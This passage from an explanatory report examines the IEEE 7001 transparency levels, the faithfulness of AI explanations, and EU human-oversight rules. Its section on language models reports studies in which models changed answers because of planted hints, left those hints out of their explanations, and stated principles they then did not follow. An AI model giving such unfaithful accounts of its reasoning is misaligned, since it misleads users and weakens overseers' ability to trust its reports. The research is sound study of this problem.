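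The published standard has the same five groups under slightly different names. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* calls the lawyers and expert witnesses "expert advisors in administrative actions or litigation". This is a little broader, since it clearly includes people who advise on regulatory proceedings that never reach a court.

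### The scale for users

The 2021 paper gives a shortened version of the users' scale that is written only for robots. Schor and colleagues quote the levels from the August 2021 draft, which cover any autonomous system.

| Level | 2021 paper, for robots | August 2021 draft, for any system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or none |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and the general principles of operation |
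| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, which explains the previous action in displayed or spoken text | A function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity |
| 4 | A "what would you do if ...?" function | A function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
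| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation of behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context |

Most of the differences probably come from the shortening and the wider range of systems. A content moderation program has no buttons or voice, so "functionality" is a safer word than one that suggests a talking robot. The main difference is level 5, which the paper left empty and the later text fills with something quite ambitious.

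A system can reach a level on the users' scale without reaching the ones below it. A designer can provide an interactive simulation instead of a manual, or both. This makes sense because the levels are different ways of informing someone, and a good simulation may make a manual unnecessary. A single number would be misleading, since a robot with a "what would you do if ...?" function and no manual meets level 4 but fails level 1. Assessors therefore list every level the system meets, such as "1, 2".

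A higher level also doesn't always take more work. When Schor and colleagues surveyed designers, 16 of 32 rated level 2 as difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. The answers matched the standard's order only at the two ends. Level 1 was easy for 17 of 32, while 26 of 32 found level 5 difficult and nobody found it easy. The sample was small, and the designers worked on very different products, including glucose meters and content moderation. Still, a company that finds training material expensive could skip level 2, add a "why" function, and advertise the higher level.

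### The scale for accident investigators

The scale for investigators, again in the shortened version for robots, runs as follows.

| Level | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during the accident, which the investigator can play back |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
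| 3 | As level 2, but the logging system conforms to an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | As level 4, with tools from the designers that help to visualise the log |

In the nursing home, a level 1 recording might show the robot rolling backwards into the visitor. At level 2, the investigator would also see that the rear sensor detected nothing and that the wheels started to reverse at 21:14:03. A level 3 log would also record the robot's decision to return to its charger, and a level 4 log would include the reason, which was that its battery had fallen to 9%. The level 5 tools would help the investigator see all this without reading thousands of lines of data.

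This scale is cumulative, like the scales for most of the groups. Each level adds to the same body of evidence and builds on the levels below it. For example, a log of the reasons for a decision isn't useful unless it also records the decision. A system graded 4 therefore also meets levels 1 to 3, so a single number is enough to describe its position on the scale.

### Why the upper levels were ahead of practice

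The working group chose a scale that required more transparency than anyone was then providing. It could have based the scale on good existing products, but most well-designed systems would then have scored highly straight away. The group followed the example of other standards in the same IEEE series, which also go well beyond what standards traditionally cover.

Level 1 asks for things that a well-designed system of 2021 already had or could easily add, such as a manual or a recording device. The requirements get steadily harder from level 2 upwards, and some depended on research that was still under way. The group tried to allow for advances in the near and medium term, such as explainable machine learning, but not for artificial general intelligence.

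The drafters thought an interactive visualisation for users was feasible, but that the "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A footnote in *IEEE P7001* points out that a language program called SHRDLU could already answer "why did you do that?" in 1972. A current chatbot will answer either question fluently, so providing these functions is no longer much of an obstacle, but the answers may not be true.

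For investigators, level 3 was difficult partly because the logging system has to conform to an existing standard, and there wasn't one for robots in general. Cars had a closed SAE standard for event data recorders and an IEEE standard under revision. Level 4 was technically harder because the reasons for a decision lie inside the robot's control system, where an outside logger normally can't reach them.

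*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a standard for recorders in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores time-stamped records and overwrites the oldest when its memory is full. One field holds a code for each decision and the reason for it, which is what level 4 calls for. But that field is optional, as are the fields for sensors and motors. In the record of a robot's operation, the draft requires little beyond the robot's clock time and a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data. A recorder could therefore conform to the draft without logging any decisions, so an assessor at level 3 has to check separately that the decisions are there.

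In the same draft, the needs of users and investigators conflict. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect what the robot does. The draft acknowledges that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its recorder to answer a user who asked "why did you just do that?" A designer who wants to serve both groups may therefore need two logs.

The drafters' two accounts of the upper levels don't quite match. In the 2021 paper, several upper levels need techniques that nobody could yet readily apply. In the August draft, all levels are "judged to be technically feasible", though each is typically more challenging than the last. Both can be true if "feasible" means achievable by a good research group. The paper's description is more useful to a manufacturer about to ship a product.

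The levels are set high, so a low grade may only reflect what was possible at the time. But high levels also give companies something to aim for and keep the scale useful as practice improves. The drafters expected machine learning systems to do badly on parts of the scale, and they argue that an assessment is especially worthwhile when it exposes such gaps.

### What a claim of compliance is worth

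Under the draft's rule, a system complies if it reaches at least level 1 for at least one group. A robot with an adequate manual therefore complies even if it provides nothing for bystanders, certifiers, investigators or lawyers. If each of the five groups received a single grade from 0 to 5, all but one of the 6⁵ = 7,776 possible results would count as compliant.

Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement that a system complies with P7001 misleading, and want companies to publish the result for each group instead. The low threshold makes some sense, because the groups are independent of one another and a simple, harmless product may need nothing more than a manual. But the bare statement would be correct under the draft's rule, and marketing departments would surely prefer it.

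An average wouldn't solve the problem either. The levels are ordered, but there is no reason to think the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Level 2 means a data logger for investigators and a document about ethical risks for lawyers, so adding the two produces a number with no clear meaning.

IEEE 7001 leaves the question of which level a system should reach to an ethical risk assessment, in which a company lists the harms its product could do, including psychological and social ones, and decides how to reduce them. It recommends the method in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. Systems that could endanger lives are generally expected to need higher levels.

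More transparency is not always better, which is another reason to leave the choice open. Secrecy is often a system's first protection against attackers, and an explanation can reveal personal information. If a toy explains why it suggested a bedtime story about hospitals, for example, a visitor might learn something about the child's health.

The examples in the standard's appendixes give some idea of what the drafters considered suitable. Schor and colleagues used two, on content moderation at a video website and credit scoring at a loan company. Both examples recommend levels 1 to 3 for users but not levels 4 and 5, even though a rejected loan applicant might want to ask what would happen if she paid off her credit card first.

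The standard also contains no advice for companies on how to reach a level. In 2017 Winfield expected it to include recommendations for fixing shortcomings in transparency, but according to IEEE, the published version only sets out what designers have to achieve and how they would demonstrate it. IEEE calls it an "umbrella" standard, under which others could write more precise versions for cars or medicine. The drafters had numbers in mind for these versions, starting with 7001.1, and said they would be one sign of success, but IEEE lists none under way in the working group.

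### Two worked examples

The standard has two uses. In a System Transparency Assessment (STA), an assessor grades a system that already exists. In a System Transparency Specification (STS), a company sets the levels that a planned system must reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the STA with a fictional toy bear called RoboTED and the STS with a cleaning robot from a fictional company called nextVac.

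| Group | RoboTED, levels assessed | nextVac, levels required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Certification agencies | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

RoboTED connects to the internet over WiFi and talks to children through a chatbot. It has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment identified physical hazards, such as tripping over the bear or an overheating battery. It also found that a child might become addicted to the toy or come to believe that it cares for them, that children and parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might gain access to it. The original design had no data recorder, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added one.

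RoboTED meets level 1 for users with a manual for parents that covers the risks of addiction, deception and excessive trust, and explains how to guard against hacking and check that personal data have been deleted. It meets level 2 with an interactive online guide for parents and children. Meeting these levels doesn't by itself make the toy safer, because a clear warning about addiction may not make the bear any less addictive.

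For the general public, RoboTED reaches level 1 because it announces that it is a robot whenever someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep. It does not meet level 2, which would require information about the data it collects. This is probably the most important result in the assessment, because the toy has cameras for eyes and a visiting friend who arrives after the announcement may not know that it can recognise faces. Separate results for each group show this gap, which a simple statement that RoboTED complies would hide.

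Certification agencies get level 2 because they can see that the bear meets a European safety standard for electric toys, and can read descriptions of the system and how the manufacturer validated it. The new data logger gives accident investigators level 2. If RoboTED crawled off a table, the log would record what its sensors detected and what its motors did, but not its decisions or the reasons for them. Lawyers and expert witnesses also get level 2, because they can have a copy of the ethical risk assessment.

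The nextVac example starts earlier, before there is a product. The company has a good reputation for domestic vacuum cleaners and wants to make a robot for hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit such places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then write the STS, draft a first product specification, and assess that specification for ethical risks. So the company picks its levels before it has assessed the risks that are supposed to determine them. The drafters deal with this by having nextVac repeat the process until the specification is feasible, suits its customers, and covers both the risks and the transparency needs.

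For users, nextVac requires an interactive online guide and a manual on use and maintenance that follows an international standard for instructions, which P7001 recommends. It doesn't require the "why" and "what if" functions of levels 3 and 4. The robot will have only a few behaviours, and lights and sounds will indicate them.

Those lights and sounds also serve patients and visitors, for whom level 1 requires the robot to be obviously a machine. For level 2, physical cues will show people where its sensors are, and public information will explain what data the robot stores and why. None of that data will be personal.

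Level 2 gives certification agencies evidence that the robot meets the relevant safety standards, along with descriptions of the system and how it was validated. Level 3 adds a simulation of the robot, which a certifier could use to test how the robot handles a blocked fire door or a crowded ward without having to arrange either.

For accident investigators, nextVac sets level 3, so the robot will log its high-level decisions. This leaves two problems unsolved. Level 3 also requires the logger to conform to an existing standard, and the example doesn't name one. And because the scale is cumulative, the robot must also meet level 1, which requires it to record its surroundings. In a hospital corridor those surroundings include patients, so it is hard to see how the robot could make a useful recording without collecting any personal data. A depth sensor that registers shapes but not faces might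 be a reasonable compromise.

The highest requirement, level 4, is for lawyers and expert witnesses, and is probably the easiest for nextVac to meet. The company already has a certified quality management system (level 1), processes for ethical governance (level 3) and complete audit trails (level 4). The only new task is the ethical risk assessment (level 2). Most of this describes the company and would be equally true of its next product, so one learns rather little about the robot from a high grade for lawyers.

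The drafters particularly value the explanations for levels that nextVac decided not to require. NextVac rejected levels 4 and 5 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A hospital can check those reasons and revisit them. If a later software update let the robot learn its own cleaning routes, the reason for leaving out level 4 would no longer hold, and the hospital could ask nextVac to start logging why the robot takes each route.

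## Does a high IEEE 7001 level mean that people learn the real reasons?

A high level does not by itself mean that people learn the real reasons. Suppose nextVac adds a "why did you just do that?" button to its cleaning robot, and the robot always replies "I was avoiding an obstacle". The reply is true when a trolley was in the way and false when the robot turned because of an error in its map. An assessor who presses the button when a trolley is in the way sees a function that explains the robot's previous action, as level 3 for users requires.

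The definition of transparency requires honest information that is relevant to causes, so it ought to exclude this robot. But the presence check that Winfield and colleagues describe doesn't test for honesty. A strict assessor could refuse to count a false explanation as an explanation, but would still need a way to discover that it was false, and the drafters' paper doesn't offer one.

How much this matters depends on how the system produces its explanations. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) points out that a system simple enough to inspect can generate an explanation directly from its decision process, so the explanation is true by design. With a neural network, software has to infer the explanation after the decision and may distort the causes. The paper also distinguishes explanations from justifications. A self-driving car might report that stopping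 for a pedestrian was lawful and safe, which justifies the stop but doesn't reveal what caused it.

Level 3 is therefore probably most informative for simple machines, such as a vacuum cleaner with twenty written rules that can report the rule it has just applied. The level means less when a chatbot reaches it, because a chatbot can produce a fluent reason for anything.

### The drafters' doubts

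Winfield and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their working group debated whether a log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts the log in context. Few people can read a log, but an explanation depends on the system's interpretation of its own behaviour, which can add errors or bias. The group also left open whether a neural network is transparent if engineers can inspect every part of it but still not understand how it behaves as a whole.

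Some of the other difficulties on their list were more practical. The field was so young that nobody knew what a standard could reasonably require, either then or over the standard's lifetime. Words may not be the best medium, since a diagram is sometimes clearer and an alarm is better when everyone nearby has to react at once. It was also hard to foresee why people would want the information, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. The last difficulties on the list are that explanations can encourage overconfidence and that transparency can conflict with security or privacy.

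They reply that assessing a learning system is still worthwhile, especially if the assessment exposes gaps. In 2021 this was a good argument. A neural network with no "why" function would have failed level 3, and a customer could have seen that. The argument is weaker now because any chatbot has such a function, so it passes and its grade no longer shows the gap.

### Do language models report what influenced them?

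A faithful explanation reports what caused an output. Nobody can simply look up the cause of a language model's output and compare it with the explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do.

Asking a model why it made a decision doesn't reliably reveal the real reasons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an answer and its explanation as the products of two separate computations. The model generates the explanation second, with the answer as part of its input, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever drove the decision. The model could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

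Researchers get around this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

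Young then ran a larger version with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate varied with the hint and the model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but had no clear relationship to model size.

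| Hint | Share of influenced cases that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. This is a problem for a "why" function, because ordinary users are much more likely to mention an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key.

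The method is not precise enough to justify the decimals. A second classifier, which searched for keywords and referred doubtful cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the judge gave 53.9% and the second classifier 97.3% on the same material, probably in part because any mention of the professor satisfied the keyword rule, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

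Young also used keywords to compare the chain of thought with the final answer that a user would read. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The study's design doesn't justify Young's interpretation of the gap as suppression, because the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons. The gap still matters for IEEE 7001, because a log that stores the chain of thought could help an accident investigator while the user gets a reply that leaves the hint out.

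### When an omission is misleading

A model that doesn't mention a hint may only be giving a short explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, where the standard test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same material, including one that made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning to see whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

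The researchers also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, so many of its omissions seem to be due to brevity. The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares beside the correct options, extra attempts made little difference.

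IEEE 7001 seems to allow a partial account of causes but not a deceptive one, and leaving out a cause can make an account both partial and deceptive. Suppose a lender's chatbot tells an applicant that her income was too low, when the decision turned on a clerk's remark that she "seemed unreliable". Her income may have been low, but she will ask for a pay rise instead of challenging the remark. She will probably ask the chatbot for the reason only once, so it doesn't help her much if the chatbot would have mentioned the remark in one of sixteen attempts.

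### Whether explanations help people predict a system

Users often want an explanation so that they know what to expect next time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this directly. They gave a model a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

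(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the score would be 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped, which is better than the hint experiments might suggest, but they gave less than half of the possible improvement.

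Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have expected it to drive on again. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates may have changed.

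A "what would you do if ...?" function, which is level 4 for users, is harder to get right because it has to predict behaviour. The closest experiment is in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which had seven models make a prediction, for instance whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, and then change the inputs so that the prediction would flip. Each task had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could run every combination and find exactly where each model's prediction changed.

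Without further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that worked but were far too large. When OpenAI's o3 had to push a house above the threshold, it chose the largest possible values for everything in 46% of cases: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer doesn't show how small a change would have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most proposals failed. On an income-prediction task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

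### What a level 3 grade means for a chatbot

A level 3 grade doesn't show how often a chatbot's explanations are true. A chatbot would reach level 3 whether its explanations mentioned 90% or 40% of the hints that influenced its answers.

A single demonstration wouldn't show whether an explanation gives the real reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and different explanations when given the same input again. An assessor who asks "why?" once therefore sees only one of many possible replies.

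A better check would change the supposed cause and run the system again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model judges it generous of Jordan to stay late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" flips the judgement, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An explanation that still praises Jordan's generosity does not describe what drove the new judgement.

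In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check and applied it to behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a small piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating AI agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused it. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars.

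An IEEE 7001 assessor could use this method. For a loan chatbot, the assessor might take 100 rejected applications, record the stated reason for each, and remove that reason from the application. If the decision rarely changes, the "why" function probably isn't giving the real reasons. The assessor would then alter details that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, such as the clerk's remark, and count how often the decision changes. This is more work than checking that a function exists, but a company that can afford a certified quality management system can surely afford these tests.

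Looking inside the model is not yet a good substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better than one that saw only the conversation. The tools usually detected the relevant feature and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

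Training on the results of such experiments made models substantially better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. This resembles a level 4 function, although it covered only yes-or-no questions. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, their explanations of new cases helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

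Researchers also haven't settled whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, and took this as evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each could predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. If self-knowledge turns out to be weak, a separate program that analyses the chatbot from outside might explain it as well as a built-in "why" function.

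Rerunning a case works for causes that an assessor can edit, such as a word in a prompt or a line in an application, but a model's unstated suspicion that someone is testing it is much harder to remove cleanly. Even in easier cases, researchers rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. A committee that wanted to add a truth test to IEEE 7001 would have to choose one of these measures and accept that the others might give different results.

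### Explanations and overconfidence

An unreliable "why" function can do harm because people often don't treat explanations sceptically. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who read long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

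This undermines one of the drafters' main aims, which was to help users trust a system about as much as it deserves. When a chatbot that reaches level 3 is wrong, it may lead users to trust it more than it deserves. The users' scale doesn't prevent this, because a system can reach its levels by offering more kinds of explanation, whether or not they are accurate.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Of the two, a manufacturer can reasonably add only sources. For example, a hospital robot could show the sensor reading behind its answer, and a loan chatbot could quote the line of the application that it relied on. The drafted levels for users don't require either.

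### How researchers have used IEEE 7001

Heinisch and colleagues' experiment with a shopping robot is one of the few studies in which the standard shaped a machine's behaviour. In the transparency condition, the robot told customers about the drills without being asked, said where the information came from, and explained how the shop would use personal data. Before handing over a bottle of mould remover, it said that it would open its hand. In the neutral condition, customers had to ask about each feature of the drills, and the robot referred them to a website for information on data protection.

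All 21 people in the transparency condition opened a customer account, which meant giving the robot their name and email address. In the neutral condition, 17 of 22 did. This is weak evidence that transparency builds trust, because the difference is only five people. The transparent robot also gestured more, asked for names with more empathy and had longer conversations, averaging 5 minutes 20 seconds instead of 3 minutes 30 seconds. Any of these could explain the difference. The instructions had also told everyone to open an account to get a discount.

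The account figures measure how people responded to the robot, not whether they learned the real reasons for its behaviour. The robot recommended a drill as cheaper, quieter and officially certified as safe. These were facts about the fictional drill, but the recommendation came from a script that a hidden operator triggered by pressing a button. A participant who asked "why did you recommend that one?" could have received a sensible answer that left out the actual cause.

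There appears to be no published System Transparency Assessment of a real product. The drafters' own example grades RoboTED, which is fictional. Schor and colleagues used the standard's levels to interview and survey designers, but didn't grade a machine. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard in a review but doesn't apply it. Without published assessments of real products, there is no public evidence on whether two assessors would give the same system the same grades, or whether people understand a system with high grades better than one with low grades.

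Researchers could start to answer the question about people with the questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems from *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024). It is available in English, German and Italian, and covers explainability, predictability and how easily people can read the robot's behaviour, among other things. If people gave robots at level 3 no better scores than robots at level 1, that would cast doubt on the levels. But the questionnaire measures perceived transparency, so a robot that gave smooth but false explanations might score very well.

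### What the numbers can't do

IEEE 7001 levels are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. Averaging them is not a valid way to rank robots, because the result can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose robot A has level 4 for accident investigators and level 1 for certifiers, while robot B has level 3 for both. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so B looks better. If levels 4 and 5 were renamed 8 and 9, their order would stay the same, but A's average would rise to 4.5 while B's stayed at 3, so A would look better.

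At level 3, users get a "why" function and lawyers get evidence of ethical governance, so a robot with level 3 for both groups is not equally transparent to both.

It is fair to call one robot more transparent than another by this standard if it is at least as good for every group and better for one. This comparison needs care on the users' scale, where levels don't build on each other. For example, a robot that meets only levels 1 and 2 has a manual and a simulation but no "why" function, while one that meets only level 3 has just the "why" function. A buyer has to decide which matters more.

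Chance and colleagues suggest presenting several qualities without averaging them, by plotting each on its own axis of a chart beside the minimum that the application needs. A hospital could do the same with the five groups in IEEE 7001 and see, for example, that a robot meets the minimum for investigators but not for visitors. For the general public, Chance and colleagues also propose a single star rating based on how many independent kinds of evidence support the required qualities. This avoids averaging as long as a surplus in one quality can't offset a shortfall in another, but it hides which group the evidence concerns, so a hospital visitor would learn more from the grade for visitors.

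## What do the standards on human oversight ask for?

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system, understand it well enough to judge its output, and can overrule or stop it. TS 8200 acknowledges that controllability is only a technical prerequisite for oversight. If a hospital runs a diagnostic system at night, when no doctor looks at the results, nobody is overseeing it, even if its stop function works well.

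The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, and deployers, such as employers or banks, which use them at work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires these overseers to be human, although TS 8200 allows monitoring software to be a controller.

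Authority is especially hard to check because it doesn't depend on the machine. A junior recruiter may have an override button but know that her manager will complain if she uses it.

### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must make sure that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

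A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Whichever route the provider takes, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
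- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last ability is very close to TS 8200, which also uses the term "safe state". The first and third have more in common with IEEE 7001, since they depend on the information that reaches the overseer. Reversing an output may be harder than it sounds. A recruiter can withdraw a rejection, but that won't help the applicant if the company has already filled the job.

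Awareness of automation bias differs from the other requirements because it is a state of mind. A provider can display daily warnings about the bias but can't make anyone think about them.

The duty is also worded fairly softly, since the provider has to enable the overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". If a recruiter accepts every recommendation without reading the CV, this doesn't by itself show that the provider broke the law. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a recruiter whose employer gives her until Friday to process 400 applications will probably trust the software more than one who has 40.

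Article 14's only numerical requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces are probably among the main users of such systems, so the exception could be large.

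### When the duties apply

Article 14 does not yet apply. Its requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

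Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. According to the European Parliament, the Commission first wanted them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The amending law also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as causes.

The law did not change the wording of Article 14, but it changed when the article applies. The Act will cover a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

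Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the ones for the AI Act, so a standard on oversight could still matter to a maker of warehouse robots.

The amending law also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter rule in Article 26 still applies to overseers, who must be competent enough for the job.

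### ISO/IEC 42105: guidance that builds on TS 8200

ISO and IEC's main project on oversight is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. Its scope, which the Serbian standards institute reproduces, defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". The document extends TS 8200 and applies to all types of organisation and the whole life cycle of a system.

ISO/IEC 42105 covers a system's life cycle, so its scope is wider than that of Article 14, which concerns the period when a system is in use. For example, an engineer who decides whether a retrained model is good enough to release could be overseeing it under the standard, even though nobody has used the new model yet.

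ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, so it probably contains only recommendations. It may still help a hospital that has never organised oversight and wants to know how others do it.

According to DIN, the German standards body, the project began on 21 August 2023. On 24 November 2025 the draft went to national standards bodies for a 12-week vote, and DIN took comments until 16 February 2026. ISO and IEC intend to publish it as a full International Standard, which would be slightly odd because TS 8200, the document it extends, is still only a technical specification.

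### What the European draft on oversight covers

The European committee JTC 21 is writing a series numbered 18229, called the *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 1 covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

All three parts are meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes Part 3 this way, and Part 3 is meant to include both requirements and guidance. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is therefore not Part 3's main audience, even though the bank chooses the overseers and decides how much time they have.

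DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of draft Part 3, is about 30 pages long, according to its contents list. A provider first identifies scenarios in which something could go wrong and works out a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time an overseer has to act before the harm occurs. That might be two weeks for an exam-scoring system and less than a second for a surgical robot.

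The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, people examine what the system has already done, as when a teacher rechecks a sample of marked exams. In alert-triggered intervention, the system or a monitor calls someone when there is a problem. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system all the time, which is expensive.

These categories are useful because they connect the type of oversight to the time available. A weekly review is fine for exam marks the school hasn't released yet, but it would come too late to help a patient during surgery.

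One clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Suppose a bank's system decides within 50 milliseconds whether to block a card payment. Nobody can review that decision before it takes effect, but someone can still switch off the whole system or unblock the card afterwards. Depending on how strict the final wording is, the provider might have to prove that intervention is infeasible and add other safeguards, or might only have to include a paragraph in the technical file.

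Another clause covers "overload and conflict", which seems to mean one person receiving too many alerts or two overseers giving opposite instructions. The text also limits how much risk may remain when a provider relies on the deployer to carry out measures. Without such limits, a provider could address almost any danger by telling the deployer in the manual to supervise the system at all times.

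Parts of the draft closely match the five abilities in Article 14. The last column of the table is inferred from the clause headings, and the draft's text may change before publication.

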